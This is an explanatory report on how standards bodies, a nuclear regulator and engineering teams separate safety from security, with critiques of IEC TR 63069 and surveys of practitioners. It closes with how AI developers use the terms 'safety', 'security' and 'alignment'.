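In general industry, safety and security both belong to the IEC's technical committee 65 (TC 65), which covers the measurement and control of industrial processes. Its subcommittee SC 65A writes IEC 61508 and, as the 61508 Association notes, the related IEC 61511 family. iTeh Standards' *SC 65A* says the subcommittee has a "horizontal safety function", meaning committees for particular industries can build on its work, as the car industry did.

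The security series, IEC 62443, comes from another part of TC 65. Working group 10 (WG 10) writes it jointly with ISA99, a committee of the International Society of Automation (ISA). According to ISA, the committee covers control systems whose compromise could lead to any of six results. One is danger to the public or employees, so safety is within the committee's scope, but the others include economic loss, the loss of confidential information and harm to national security.

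Car electronics have their own subcommittee, ISO/TC 22/SC 32, with 38 participating members. ISO lists separate working groups within it for functional safety (WG 8), cybersecurity (WG 11), software updates (WG 12), driving automation (WG 13), safety and AI (WG 14) and perception sensors (WG 16). WG 8 is responsible for ISO 26262. iTeh Standards' *ISO/TC 22/SC 32/WG 11* lists WG 11's documents, which include the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 and a guide to auditing a carmaker's security management. The emergency brake concerns at least five of these groups, because it has parts that can fail, connections that someone can attack, an update channel, a learned detector, and a camera and radar.

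Two more committees belong to JTC 1, which ISO and the IEC run jointly for information technology. SC 27 deals with protecting information and the technology that handles it, including cryptography and security management, according to the German standards institute DIN's page *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 "Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection"*. SC 42 deals with AI.

The table gives the position in late 2026. The entries for cars come from BSI's *AUE/32/1*, the work programme of a British committee.

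| Group | Subject | Main document | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC SC 65A | Functional safety in industry | IEC 61508 | Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November |
| IEC TC 65 WG 10, with ISA99 | Security of industrial control systems | IEC 62443 | Development continues |
| ISO/TC 22/SC 32 WG 8 | Functional safety of vehicles | ISO 26262 | Public comment on the revision began on 14 October |
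| ISO/TC 22/SC 32 WG 11 | Cybersecurity of vehicles | ISO/SAE 21434 | A companion report on verification and validation came out in November |
| ISO/TC 22/SC 32 WG 14 | Safety and AI in vehicles | ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024; a two-part ISO 8800 is at the proposal stage |
| JTC 1/SC 27 | Information security | ISO/IEC 27000 family | A new ISO/IEC 27000 came out in July |
| JTC 1/SC 42 | AI | ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI and functional safety | A joint project with SC 65A is to add requirements |
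| IEC TC 65 WG 20 | Links between IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 | IEC TR 63069 | First edition; Germany has a project for a specification with the same number |

In each industry, the safety standard and the security standard have the same parent committee, so the division is between groups of experts below it. The division can be even narrower within a country. The British committee AUE/32/1 follows WG 8, WG 11, WG 12, WG 13 and WG 14, so it prepares the British position on both ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434.

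Committees also give one another access to documents. The car subcommittee exchanges documents with SC 27 and SC 42. It can also see SC 65A's documents, but SC 65A cannot see the car subcommittee's. Access links committees only weakly, since nobody has to read the documents.

### How each committee gets its own vocabulary

ISO/IEC Guide 51 is for people who draft safety standards, and IEC Guide 120 is its counterpart for security. The IEC also has an advisory committee for each subject, ACOS for safety and ACSEC for security. The two guides agree on the definition of risk, but competing definitions persist in the standards. In the 2017 message to which Tockey replied, Ladkin urged the two committees to sort them out.

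The guides give drafters different starting points. According to *The Notion of Security Risk*, engineers following Guide 51 first identify hazards, then assess the worst harm each could lead to and estimate how likely the hazard is and how likely that harm is to follow. A committee that works this way needs exact definitions of "hazard" and "harm" but can work for years without defining "attacker".

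Each committee then tends to check a new definition against its own earlier documents. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), better known as IEC TR 63069, notes that definitions are consistent within each field but can clash when somebody applies both sets of standards to one system. Its glossary contains examples from IEC 62443, which defines an asset as an object that an organisation owns or looks after and that has value to the organisation. A factory worker is not an asset in this sense, although injury to that worker is the most obvious kind of harm in IEC 61508. IEC 62443 also defines a countermeasure partly as something that minimises "the harm it can cause", meaning the harm from a threat or an attack, so IEC TR 63069 adds a note that these words "do not relate to functional safety".

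Harbsafe, a research project on which Ladkin worked, found 68 terms with more than one definition in IEC 61508, the parts of IEC 62443 that existed in January 2017, Guide 51 and a draft of Guide 120, according to *"Protected" Environments* (Ladkin, 2018). *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508* (Ladkin, 2019) gives a figure of around 60 for IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 alone. About half of those terms have definitions that differ moderately or significantly. The definitions of the rest presumably differ only in wording and cause less trouble.

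Committees are also slow to correct a definition once it is in a standard. In 2017 the teams that maintain IEC 61508 asked the 31 countries taking part in SC 65A for suggestions and received almost 300. Ladkin expected the third edition by about March 2022, but it will probably appear some five years later than that.

### IEC TR 63069 and its critics

TC 65 started work on IEC TR 63069 because it was worried that security incidents could affect safety functions in industrial control systems, many of which were now networked. The committee wanted to know whether to manage safety and security "in cooperation, integrated, or separate". It gave the job to a new working group, WG 20, whose full name includes "Framework to bridge the requirements for safety and security" (DIN, 2021).

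The group chose cooperation. Its report distinguishes a "safety domain", the work that assigned people do under IEC 61508, from a "security domain", the equivalent work under IEC 62443. Specialists in each domain are supposed to share and review conflicts at every stage of a system's life. For example, restricting communication may improve security but slow a safety function. Tahara, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicts Between PSIRT and Safety Teams*, complain that the report recommends coordination without adequately explaining how, and suppliers have found it hard to apply.

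The first of the report's guiding principles caused most of the argument. It recommends that security countermeasures protect safety functions effectively, and that engineers evaluate the safety functions on "the assumption of effective (security) countermeasures". The report calls the protected area a "security environment", which it defines as one where all relevant countermeasures are "in place and effective". Ladkin reduces the resulting procedure to four steps:

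1. assess the security risks and choose measures against them;
2. treat those measures together as the security environment;
3. carry out the safety risk analysis on the assumption that security is assured;
4. develop the rest of the system as usual.

Ladkin accepts recommending effective security but objects to step 3, because no step requires anyone to check that the security assessment was complete. If the security team overlooks a threat, the safety team will assume that the system is protected against it, even though nobody has considered it.

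Ladkin's example is a control computer in one building that runs a turbine in another. Engineers who assume a secure environment will still add a check for data corrupted by noise on the cable, but they will see no need to encrypt the messages. An employee who can reach a repeater between the buildings can then read and change them. Ladkin asked the mailing list whether anyone knew of a civilian system with an impenetrable security environment, and argued that a standard should not assume an architecture that nobody has built.

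A document from ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, uses the same term in a way that Ladkin prefers. It requires the description of a security environment to list the assets, the threats, and the people or things that might carry out those threats. A safety engineer can see from this list which attacks the protection covers, and can ask about any that are missing.

Ladkin repeated the criticism in *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis* (2020), presented at a safety conference in York. At the same conference, Thomas's *A Comment on IEC TR 63069* (2020) called the technical report "a misleading guide" to the cybersecurity that safety-critical digital systems need.

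The principle has some merit, because few safety engineers can judge whether a signature check is sound, so they have to rely on somebody else's work. If the emergency brake's safety team assumes that every car has the weights the manufacturer released, it can keep using its test results. The assumption does little damage if the team writes it down, names the person responsible for it and withdraws it when that person reports a problem. But the report defines the environment as effective from the start, which leaves no room for doubt about it. The assumption also doesn't help with the striped board, because whoever paints it doesn't have to get past a countermeasure.

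Critics also had trouble getting their comments considered. Comments on an IEC draft go first to a national committee, which decides what to pass on. Harbsafe submitted its count of 68 terms this way, and Ladkin believes that someone filtered it out. The published report lists only twelve "terms with multiple definitions", six of which, according to Ladkin, have a single definition. As far as Ladkin knew, the formal comments never reached WG 20, and he says that individual members who saw the criticism ignored it. This is one side's account of the dispute, but the route for comments may have mattered. The German committee responsible for the report was the committee for IT security in automation, so safety engineers in Germany depended on a security committee to forward their objections.

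TC 65 tried to go further in December 2020 with IEC's *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS*. This specification set requirements as well as giving advice, and it had a section on resolving conflicts between safety and security. It was a provisional document, which the IEC has to convert or withdraw after four years at most, and the IEC withdrew it in January 2025.

IEC TR 63069 is still in its first edition. IEC gives 2026 as its stability date, when the committee has to decide whether to reconfirm, amend, replace or withdraw it. DIN's *Framework for safety and security* records a project, begun in April 2025, to prepare a successor, a technical specification numbered IEC/TS 63069. It is to contain requirements as well as recommendations, so an assessor could check whether a company had met the requirements.

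The same dispute affected IEC 61508. In 2019 Ladkin proposed that engineers must, rather than should, consider security vulnerabilities during the hazard and risk analysis. Any security requirements would then have to address those vulnerabilities, and somebody would have to meet those requirements. A rival proposal explicitly excluded security analysis from the standard. Countries have now voted on a compromise text, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). Its only binding requirements on security concern the hazard and risk analysis. It refers readers to IEC 62443 and the ISO/IEC 27000 family for the rest, and to IEC TR 63069 for advice on coordinating safety and security.

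### Did security experts help to write the rules on AI and safety?

SC 42, which JTC 1 created (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan*, 2024), is the newest of the main committees. Its 2024 report on AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC TR 5469, is a technical report like IEC TR 63069 and so contains no requirements. ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists a follow-up project called "Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements" and a joint working group of SC 42 and SC 65A, in which SC 42 has the administrative lead.

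Neither partner in the joint group is a security committee. ISO's page for SC 42 lists SC 65A among the committees that can see its documents, whereas ISO's page for SC 27, the information security committee, lists SC 65A's parent, TC 65. These pages list partner committees, not individual experts, so they do not show whether security experts took part in the group. Some national bodies may well have sent people with a security background, but the arrangement between the two committees does not require it.

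Security specialists have joint groups of their own. In 2022 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 shared one with the car subcommittee, on the cybersecurity of connected vehicle devices. WG 20 joined safety with security, and SC 42's group joins AI with safety. A learned component that someone might attack needs expertise in AI, safety and security, but none of these groups formally brings together all three.

The car industry is better placed because its working groups on cybersecurity and on safety and AI belong to one subcommittee, though this only makes it easier for the groups to talk.

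### One nuclear regulator with two sets of principles

Regulators can be divided in the same way, even within a single organisation. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) oversees both safety and security at nuclear sites. Its inspectors use the Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs) to assess safety and the Security Assessment Principles (SyAPs) to assess security.

In *Assuring Safety and Security*, Nikita Johnson (2020) compared the two documents to test part of the Safety-Security Assurance Framework from the earlier paper with Kelly. Johnson sorted more than 100 pages of principles under headings such as risk, proportionality and process, then compared the passages under each heading.

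Many of the principles overlapped because ONR had modelled the security document on the safety one. The documents use nearly the same words to require a safety case that demonstrates high standards of nuclear safety and a security plan that demonstrates high standards of nuclear security. But Johnson found no clear statement of how closely the safety case and security plan have to agree. If the safety case requires a process to stop in an emergency and the security plan requires it to keep running, the operator has no rule for choosing between two approved documents.

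The SAPs and SyAPs also treat risk differently. The SAPs define risk as the chance that a hazard adversely affects "someone or something", and they rely on the ALARP principle and a duty of care to individuals. The SyAPs focus on managing risk in the operation of a site and contain no such duty. Johnson concluded that it was unclear who was responsible for harm to people resulting from a security problem, which is much the same gap that altered weights expose in a car.

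The SAPs say early on that an operator's effort should match the size of the hazard. The SyAPs discuss proportionality for old and ageing sites but not for new ones. Neither document explains what a proportionate response is, so an operator that wants money for joint work may have to argue for it separately to each side.

Two other gaps concern coordination. Both documents cover the whole life of a site, but neither explains when safety and security teams should exchange results. Under the SAPs, designers should make sure that safety and security measures do not compromise one another. Johnson found no matching request in the SyAPs, so security engineers have no written reason to respond when safety engineers consult them.

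These findings rest on one person's judgement, because Johnson devised the headings and did all the sorting alone. The aim was to test whether the headings were useful, not to audit ONR. The comparison also covers only the documents. Inspectors may talk to one another far more than their guidance requires, or ONR may have filled some of the gaps since 2020. Still, anyone can check the documents to see whether the passages are missing, which makes this firmer evidence than an impression of how the two sides get along.

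### Two systems for reporting incidents

A company may have to report the same incident to more than one authority. Chris Johnson's *Organisational, political and technical barriers to the integration of safety and cyber-security* (2015) explains why the reporting schemes for cyber-incidents had remained separate from those for accidents. This separation caused confusion and inconsistency whenever a cyber-attack undermined the safe operation of a system such as a power network.

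One barrier is the same conflict between openness and secrecy that affects safety cases. People who run accident reporting schemes share the details as widely as they can, but publicising the details of a break-in might encourage others to copy it.

The schemes also belong to different authorities. Telecoms regulators conventionally collected the data on cyber-incidents, while transport and energy regulators were responsible for safety. Suppose an attacker alters the model weights in a fleet of cars, and several of the cars hit pedestrians. A road-safety regulator might receive reports of a few collisions and a cyber authority might receive a report about a server, but only someone who saw both could connect them.

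The last barrier is the reasoning that investigators use. After an accident, they ask what would have happened if some factor had been absent. If the brake would have worked with a clean lens, then dirt was a cause, and a better way of cleaning the lens should prevent a repeat. The same reasoning can explain a past attack, but it is a poor guide to the next one, because a determined attacker will look for another route. A combined database could hold both kinds of incident, but closing an accident case would usually mean that somebody had removed the cause, while closing an attack case might mean only that one route no longer worked.

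## What do studies of practitioners show about separate teams?

Committees and regulators separate safety from security in their documents, and several researchers have asked engineers whether companies divide the work the same way. Most described two groups who assess risks separately, seldom talk during a project and have few colleagues trained in both fields. But the studies are mostly small and usually include more people from one field than the other. None counted the dangers that companies missed because their teams were separate.

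### Five Japanese suppliers

In January 2025, Tahara and colleagues, the critics of IEC TR 63069, interviewed five large Japanese suppliers that make industrial control systems, industrial robots and other networked products. One of the researchers conducted all the interviews online, each lasting an hour to an hour and a half, and took notes without recording. The interviewees could correct the notes and decide how much to disclose. Seven people took part, one of them only by questionnaire.

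At many of the companies, safety engineers start work while a product is still being planned. They use methods such as failure mode and effects analysis, which lists how each part could fail and what would follow. Security engineers tend to start once somebody has decided what the product will do. An interviewee at company A thought this was unavoidable because nobody can consider security before the functional requirements exist. This is partly true, since a threat analysis needs an asset to protect. But by then the designers may have made choices that are hard to reverse. If they have already decided that every car will receive new weights over the cellular link, the security team for the emergency brake can protect the link but can hardly question whether the car should have it. Company C had a policy of analysing threats from the planning stage, but cooperation in daily work was still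 insufficient.

Problems discovered late are also harder to fix. An interviewee at company B said it was hard to change anything on the safety side after shipment, because the product then had to repeat its certification tests.

Safety had more authority than security at these companies. The interviewee at company A called the two fields "different religions" and pointed out that safety had been around for a hundred years. People at company E put protecting human life ahead of protecting assets. That order is sensible when the two compete, but misleading when damage to an asset injures people, as with altered model weights.

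Most interviewees said their companies had almost nobody who understood both fields and could mediate between them. An interviewee at company A said experts' knowledge of the two fields was split "100:0 or 0:100", never 60:40. Company C trained its quality department in product security but rarely trained anyone in the other direction. The interviewee at company D wanted a programme where each side could learn from the other but found it hard to decide what to cover.

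The interviewees' careers don't quite fit this picture. Four of the seven had some experience in both fields, and two of those had worked at least ten years in safety and at least two in security. The companies may have put forward the few people they had with a mixed background. Experience in both fields may also not be enough to give someone the authority to mediate.

### Why few conflicts came to light

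Some of the companies said that safety and security rarely conflicted. One conflict concerned encryption. Company A wanted to encrypt its products' messages but feared the effect on performance, because its products must not stop even for a moment. It was willing to use a hash instead, which is a short value calculated from a message that lets the receiver detect changes to it. Anyone on the network could still read the message, so the company would give up confidentiality to protect availability.

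Tahara and colleagues doubt that the lack of other conflicts means the teams work well together. The interviewee at company B said there had been no confrontation, but added that it was difficult to argue once somebody raised a safety risk. The two teams also assessed risks separately, so they had few chances to discover disagreements.

In a hypothetical case, the safety team for a car's emergency brake requires the detector to be ready one second after the car starts. The security team requires the car to check the signature on the detector's weights at every start, which takes two seconds. Each team's document is complete and consistent, and the conflict appears only when a programmer tries to satisfy both.

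The researchers give two further explanations. Customers and regulators had so far asked for little security, so security requirements seldom overlapped with safety requirements. Some security teams were also too inexperienced to notice the problems. Both explanations suggest that the number of reported conflicts is a poor measure of cooperation. A company with a weak security team may report none, and the number may rise when it hires better people. The researchers expect more serious conflicts as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act increases the demands on suppliers. They propose a shared forum where either team can raise a conflict, but this works only if somebody notices the conflict first.

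### How often the two sides talk

The largest survey of safety engineers on this subject is Gleirscher and Nyokabi's *System Safety Practice* (2019). Between July and September 2017, they advertised an online questionnaire in LinkedIn professional groups, on mailing lists and elsewhere, and received 124 full or partial responses. Most respondents worked in Europe or the United States, and the most common industries were aerospace and cars. Of the respondents, 95 answered a question about how far they agreed with ten statements on safety and security. The table shows the answers for eight of those statements, excluding people who said they didn't know.

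| Statement | Agreed | Neither | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two kinds of practitioner rarely interact during requirements work | 60 | 13 | 10 |
| They rarely interact during assurance | 53 | 16 | 12 |
| Security is a prerequisite for safety | 59 | 14 | 18 |
| Safety is a prerequisite for security | 29 | 23 | 40 |
| Safety practitioners depend on security practitioners | 59 | 15 | 15 |
| Security practitioners depend on safety practitioners | 29 | 28 | 30 |
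| Safety assurance requires security assurance | 66 | 9 | 13 |
| A lack of collaboration is hazardous | 73 | 12 | 5 |

About seven in ten of those with an opinion said contact was rare during requirements work, and about two in three said the same about assurance. Requirements work is the stage the Japanese security engineers joined late, so the two studies support each other to some extent. But nobody counted meetings, and "rarely" could mean once a month to one respondent and never to another.

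Most respondents thought that safety depends on security, but they disagreed about whether security depends on safety. Gleirscher and Nyokabi suggest that the second dependence is harder to grasp. The thieves who jumped on car roofs to release the doors exploited it. A safety engineer who doesn't expect security to depend on safety has little reason to tell the security team about a new safety feature, but the survey did not test whether safety engineers actually fail to share this information.

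Respondents' comments complicate the Japanese account of who has authority. Twenty-four people described a workplace that undervalued or misunderstood safety. Nine of them had trouble getting others to accept their findings, and five complained of late decisions. One wrote that safety staff are "the last to get the inputs". Security engineers in Japan said much the same about their own position. Both groups may be right, if designers outrank safety engineers and safety engineers outrank security engineers. In that case, being consulted late is partly a problem for any specialist who checks other people's designs, and putting safety and security in one team would not necessarily solve it.

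### Conflicts after a system enters service

After release, frequent security patches conflict with finished safety checks. Hollerer, Kastner and Sauter (2021), in *Safety und Security*, asked six Austrian companies about this and other topics in a 70-question online survey. The companies worked in energy and building technology, public transport, vehicle technology, automation, logistics and process engineering.

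One participant had found a workable compromise, certifying only the core functions that mattered for safety and regularly updating the external interfaces around them. The participant also placed separate software between the interfaces and the applications, and could update it independently. A carmaker could likewise certify the braking logic and regularly update the cellular unit. This approach would not help with the pedestrian detector, because the weights that need updating are part of the safety function.

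The Austrian companies did some of their safety and security work together. All of them analysed risks or threats, and 78% of participants had already carried out acceptance tests and a risk analysis that covered both safety and security. But the scope and method varied widely. Some used a process safety method adapted to cover security as well, while ordinary IT security audits covered only security. A third left their supply chain out of their risk management.

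Car engineers have reported trouble with the same kind of change. Huber, Brunner and colleagues interviewed eight safety and security practitioners in the industry for *Roadblocks on the Highway to Secure Cars* (2018). According to Gleirscher and Nyokabi's summary, the main weakness was in tracing how a security-related change to a system affects its safety. For the emergency brake, this would mean the security team could issue a patch without anyone being able to list which parts of the safety case it affected.

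In civil aviation, the tension affects people who operate systems as well as those who design them. Pettersen and Bjørnskau (2015), in *Organizational contradictions between safety and security*, studied how people in Norwegian aviation perceived the challenges of combining safety and security. They found that safety and security practices can conflict. A well-known example from outside their study is the reinforced cockpit door. Airlines fitted these doors after the attacks of September 2001 to stop hijackers, but in 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 used one to lock the captain out.

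Bieder and Pettersen Gould write in *The Coupling of Safety and Security* (2020) that airport security screeners and safety staff have different training, use different technology and work in completely different ways. Separate regulations and some of the airports' contracts reinforce the divide. Yet staff often have to deal with a danger before anyone has decided whether it is a safety or a security matter. Pettersen Gould also co-wrote the Norwegian study, so the two accounts are not independent.

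The two fields may also make their rules differently. *Security risk management in Norwegian aviation meets nordic traditions of risk management* compares aviation with the petroleum industry, where safety regulation rests on democratic ideals of working life and on the idea that people trust rules more if they helped make them. The need for secrecy makes this participation harder to arrange in security.

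### Disagreements among security engineers

Wagner (2025), in *Cross-Divisional Cybersecurity Risk Management in Automotive*, found similar problems among people who all work on security, which suggests that the difference between safety and security is not the only cause. Wagner, a researcher at the German institute Fraunhofer AISEC, interviewed security professionals at six carmakers about vehicle engineering, production and "backend" services, the servers that communicate with the cars.

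Fraunhofer AISEC's article on the research, *Mastering Cross-Divisional Cybersecurity Risk Management in the Automotive Industry*, gives examples of the divisions' vocabulary. Vehicle engineers might talk about "threat scenarios" and "attack paths", IT security staff about "risk scenarios" and "likelihood", and production staff about "threat vectors" and "security levels". Each division used its own terms consistently, but it was hard to compare a risk in the car with a risk on a server because the divisions also used different scales and tools, from Excel sheets to specialised software.

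Four of the six carmakers had some strategy for managing security risks across divisions, but often applied it inconsistently. Divisions rarely shared their assumptions or the damage scenarios they had found. For example, vehicle engineers know in detail how an attack could injure road users, but the people who run the servers may never see that analysis.

The article illustrates the consequences with software updates, a case close to the running example. For an update to be secure, the factory has to put the right cryptographic keys into the car, the backend has to protect the signing keys and the update servers, and the vehicle's software has to check each update. A failure by any of the three divisions may let an attacker install malicious software. If each division assumes the others have done their part, all three can produce a satisfactory risk assessment for a car that accepts altered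 weights.

This weakens the case that language is a problem mainly between safety and security. Departments that work separately, follow different standards and buy different tools may develop different vocabularies whatever their subject. Safety terms also differ between industries, and some of Gleirscher and Nyokabi's respondents found questions hard to answer for that reason.

### What recurs across the studies

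The table compares the main studies. It also includes a much larger survey, Ponemon Institute's *Securing the modern vehicle* (2019), whose 593 respondents worked on or assessed the security of car components.

| Study | Who took part | Method | Main finding on divided work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tahara and colleagues | 7 people at 5 large Japanese suppliers | Interviews, one questionnaire | Security starts later and has less authority | Only one person held a safety post |
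| Gleirscher and Nyokabi | 124 safety practitioners, mainly in Europe and the US | Online survey | Contact is rare in requirements work and assurance | Volunteers, almost none from security |
| Hollerer and colleagues | 6 Austrian companies | Online questionnaire | Risk analyses differ widely in scope and method | Percentages based on very few answers |
| Huber and colleagues | 8 practitioners in the car industry | Interviews | Effects of security changes on safety are hard to trace | Very small sample from one industry |
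| Pettersen and Bjørnskau | People in Norwegian civil aviation | Field study | Safety and security practices can conflict | Concerns perceptions, in one industry |
| Wagner | Security professionals at 6 carmakers | Interviews | Security divisions use different terms and risk scales | Does not compare safety with security |
| Ponemon Institute | 593 people in car security | Survey | 84% worried that security practices were not keeping pace | Covers only the security side |

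The best-supported finding is late or missing contact between safety and security teams. Security engineers in Japan and safety engineers in Europe and the United States both described it, although they answered different questions.

The evidence on authority is more mixed. Only Tahara and colleagues directly describe safety overruling security. Johnson and Kelly say that safety teams are often large and well established while security teams are small and have fewer skilled people, but they take this from earlier publications and did not survey anyone. Security staff in the car industry do seem to have trouble raising concerns. Black Duck, a company that sells software security products, reports from the Ponemon survey that 52% of respondents knew software weaknesses could harm a vehicle's occupants, but only 31% felt able to raise such concerns with senior managers. The obstacle in that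 case was senior management, and the survey does not show whether safety engineers found it any easier to raise concerns.

Researchers may have a similar bias. The literature review *Bringing symmetry between and within safety and security cultures in high-risk organizations* found that they tend to analyse security culture with concepts from safety culture.

Several sources indicate that few people are trained in both safety and security. Many participants in Mohamad and colleagues' study of security evidence were fairly new to security. *Cybersecurity Practices in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (2026), a study of Croatian companies that install industrial control systems, cites earlier interviews showing that employers had often added security tasks to existing jobs without adequate training. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes a workshop where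 invited experts judged a tool for analysing safety and security together. All the experts had at least three years of experience in safety modelling, but some had only one year in security.

By contrast, participants in the German interviews for *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (2025), a study of ordinary software companies, mentioned a lack of knowledge or staff only 5 times. They mentioned problems of process and organisation 34 times and problems of complexity 32 times. Staff shortages may be worse where products can injure people, because fewer engineers know both fields. Interviewees may also talk about shortages more when a researcher asks about training, as Tahara and colleagues did.

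The evidence on language is weaker than one might expect from the number of conflicting definitions. Tahara and colleagues name terminology as one of the differences between the two teams, but the examples they report from their interviews are about timing, money, authority and training. Wagner's evidence is much more specific but concerns security divisions. None of these studies describes a safety engineer and a security engineer making a wrong decision because they misunderstood a word. Such cases may well exist but go unreported in interviews, since people often don't realise they have misunderstood each other.

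Other findings come from a single study and need more support. Only Gleirscher and Nyokabi reported that safety's dependence on security differs from security's dependence on safety. Only company C described training that went mainly in one direction, and only one Austrian participant described certifying a core and updating the parts around it.

### How far the answers can be trusted

The samples are small and also unbalanced. Six of Tahara and colleagues' seven interviewees worked in security or product development. The seventh led safety at company B but had more than twenty years' experience in security and at most two in safety. The study's account of safety's dominance therefore comes almost entirely from people with a background in security, and a career safety engineer might have described the same meetings differently.

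Gleirscher and Nyokabi's survey has the opposite problem, because only three respondents described themselves as IT security practitioners and only four knew any method for analysing security threats. Some of those who said that safety and security staff rarely interact may not have known about contact elsewhere in their company. The researchers excluded "don't know" answers, which removes some of this uncertainty, but answers based on mistaken impressions would still have been counted.

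Tahara and colleagues did not interview both a safety engineer and a security engineer about the same product at any of their five companies, though comparing the two engineers' answers would have been more informative. Company C supplied two people, but both worked in security. At company E, the researchers heard from a security manager and a developer.

People also chose whether to take part. In the online groups where Gleirscher and Nyokabi could estimate a response rate, between 0.1% and 5% of members replied. Engineers frustrated with their colleagues may be more willing to spend twenty minutes on a questionnaire. A company that agrees to discuss security with researchers is probably more interested in it than most, so studies that recruit through companies may make practice look better than it is. These biases have opposite effects, and nobody can say which is larger.

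Some of Gleirscher and Nyokabi's respondents complained that certain questions encouraged a particular answer. Few engineers would want to deny that collaboration is useful, so the answers of the 73 people who called a lack of it hazardous are less informative than those of the 60 who said that contact was rare. Wagner's interviewees all rated the benefit of managing security risks across divisions as high or very high, but they may not have seen it work.

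Confidentiality limits all this research. Tahara and colleagues let interviewees decide how much to disclose, and the participants in the German software study asked the researchers not to publish even anonymised transcripts. Bieder and Pettersen Gould note that security researchers may have to keep their results confidential, whereas safety researchers aim for openness. Companies are probably least willing to describe their most serious failures of cooperation.

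### Has anyone counted the missed dangers?

Slow meetings and resentful colleagues are problems, but they don't necessarily make a product dangerous. The more serious concern is a missed interaction, a danger that arises from safety and security factors together and that neither team records in its analysis. None of these studies reports how many such dangers there were.

There is a theoretical reason to expect problems when teams work separately. *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018), an earlier version of Gleirscher and Nyokabi's paper, refers to Conway's observation that a system comes to resemble the communication structure of the organisation that builds it. If two teams don't talk, the connections between their parts of the product may get little attention. The paper adds that engineers who do talk can still lose track of how a critical change affects everything connected to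 it.

The Austrian questionnaire came closest to measuring actual harm, because it asked about past incidents. A third of participants had experienced at least one incident that affected functional safety, and cybersecurity was involved in 67% of those incidents. Hollerer and colleagues conclude that safety and security depend directly on each other.

However, the percentages come from very few answers. Most of the figures in the study are close to multiples of one ninth, which suggests nine sets of answers from six companies. One company makes, integrates and operates systems, another integrates and operates them, and the other four have one role each. That makes nine roles, so the researchers may have counted the first company three times and the second twice. If so, "a third" means three roles, which could all belong to one company, and 67% probably means two incidents out of three. The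 study also doesn't describe the incidents, so "involved" could mean that an attacker disabled a safety function or that a security measure interfered with one.

By contrast, a review of more than 370 incident and accident reports published between 2000 and 2016 found none that listed an IT security problem as a root cause. The review, which Gleirscher and Nyokabi drew on before their survey, included 212 reports from aviation, 73 from the car industry and 60 from railways. Attacks that hurt people may have been very rare in those industries at the time. But the reports, especially those on cars, often contained little about less obvious causes, and an investigator who doesn't look for an attack is unlikely to find one. Authorities also tend to collect reports of cyber-incidents separately, so the reviewers may have missed some relevant cases.

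The two results don't contradict each other, because one comes from a few companies recalling their own incidents and the other from published investigations in different industries. Neither can show how many dangers the teams missed, because an incident may come from a danger that both teams recorded and the company accepted, and a danger that neither team recorded may go for years without hurting anyone. To find out, somebody would have to check each incident against what the safety and security teams had written beforehand.

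## How do the people who build learned components use these words?

None of those studies was designed to question the people who train neural networks. The machine-learning team working on the emergency brake affects its safety and security as much as the other two teams do, and has its own vocabulary. AI developers took many words from safety and security engineering, changed their meanings, and in some cases changed them again as AI systems improved.

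### "AI safety" and "AI security"

When AI safety began to attract attention in the mid-2000s, the people discussing it were mostly thinking about hypothetical machines at least as capable as humans. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* recounts that they wanted such machines to share human values and stay under human control. They used "safety" to mean protecting humanity from the machine, and hardly considered human attackers.

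*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) brought the term "safety" closer to its meaning in ordinary engineering, and a safety engineer could follow most of the paper's language. It dealt with "accidents" in machine-learning systems, such as harmful side effects of a task, and treated security as a separate but closely related field.

The term has since widened. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also covers malicious use, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, and defines safety to include preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes". By the intent criterion, malicious use is a security matter. Researchers also disagree about which field contains the other. Qi and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Hendrycks and others that puts many security problems under AI safety, and a 2023 definition from the security community that makes AI safety part of AI security.

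The meaning of "AI security" has changed just as much, according to *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda that Gekker, Steratore and colleagues published in July 2026. A decade ago the term mainly meant adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs and training data designed to make a model fail. The striped board would be a typical example. The term now also covers protecting model weights from theft, testing whether a model would help people carry out cyberattacks, using AI to defend networks, and containing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Some people extend it further, to AI's role in national security strategy.

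A machine-learning engineer who says a new detector has "passed the safety tests" might mean that it rarely misses pedestrians, or that testers tried to make it fail and couldn't. The safety team would probably assume the first meaning.

### Khlaaf's objection to "alignment"

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argued that AI developers had borrowed terms and techniques from safety and security without noticing what these were designed for. Khlaaf wrote the paper for the security company Trail of Bits, and it reached a wider audience through a preprint server in June 2026.

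The first target is "alignment", which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values. Engineers already use the word "requirement" for a statement of what people want from a system. Safety engineers also ask what harm the system could do even if it met all its requirements.

Khlaaf gives an example from automated driving. One system requirement is that the car must get into the right lane for its next turn. A safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force somebody driving legally to speed up, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that cuts in sharply before its turn meets the first requirement but breaks the second, and developers who checked only whether it did what they wanted would be satisfied with it.

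The fitness function for the emergency brake poses the same danger because a detector that avoids ghost braking exactly as the manufacturer asked may miss more people.

Khlaaf argues that somebody has to carry out a risk assessment however good the intentions are, because well-meant specifications still produce harms that nobody foresaw. This anticipates the reply that a properly aligned system would be safe, since human values include not running people over. Khlaaf's argument seems right, because wanting to avoid harm doesn't tell an engineer which harms are possible.

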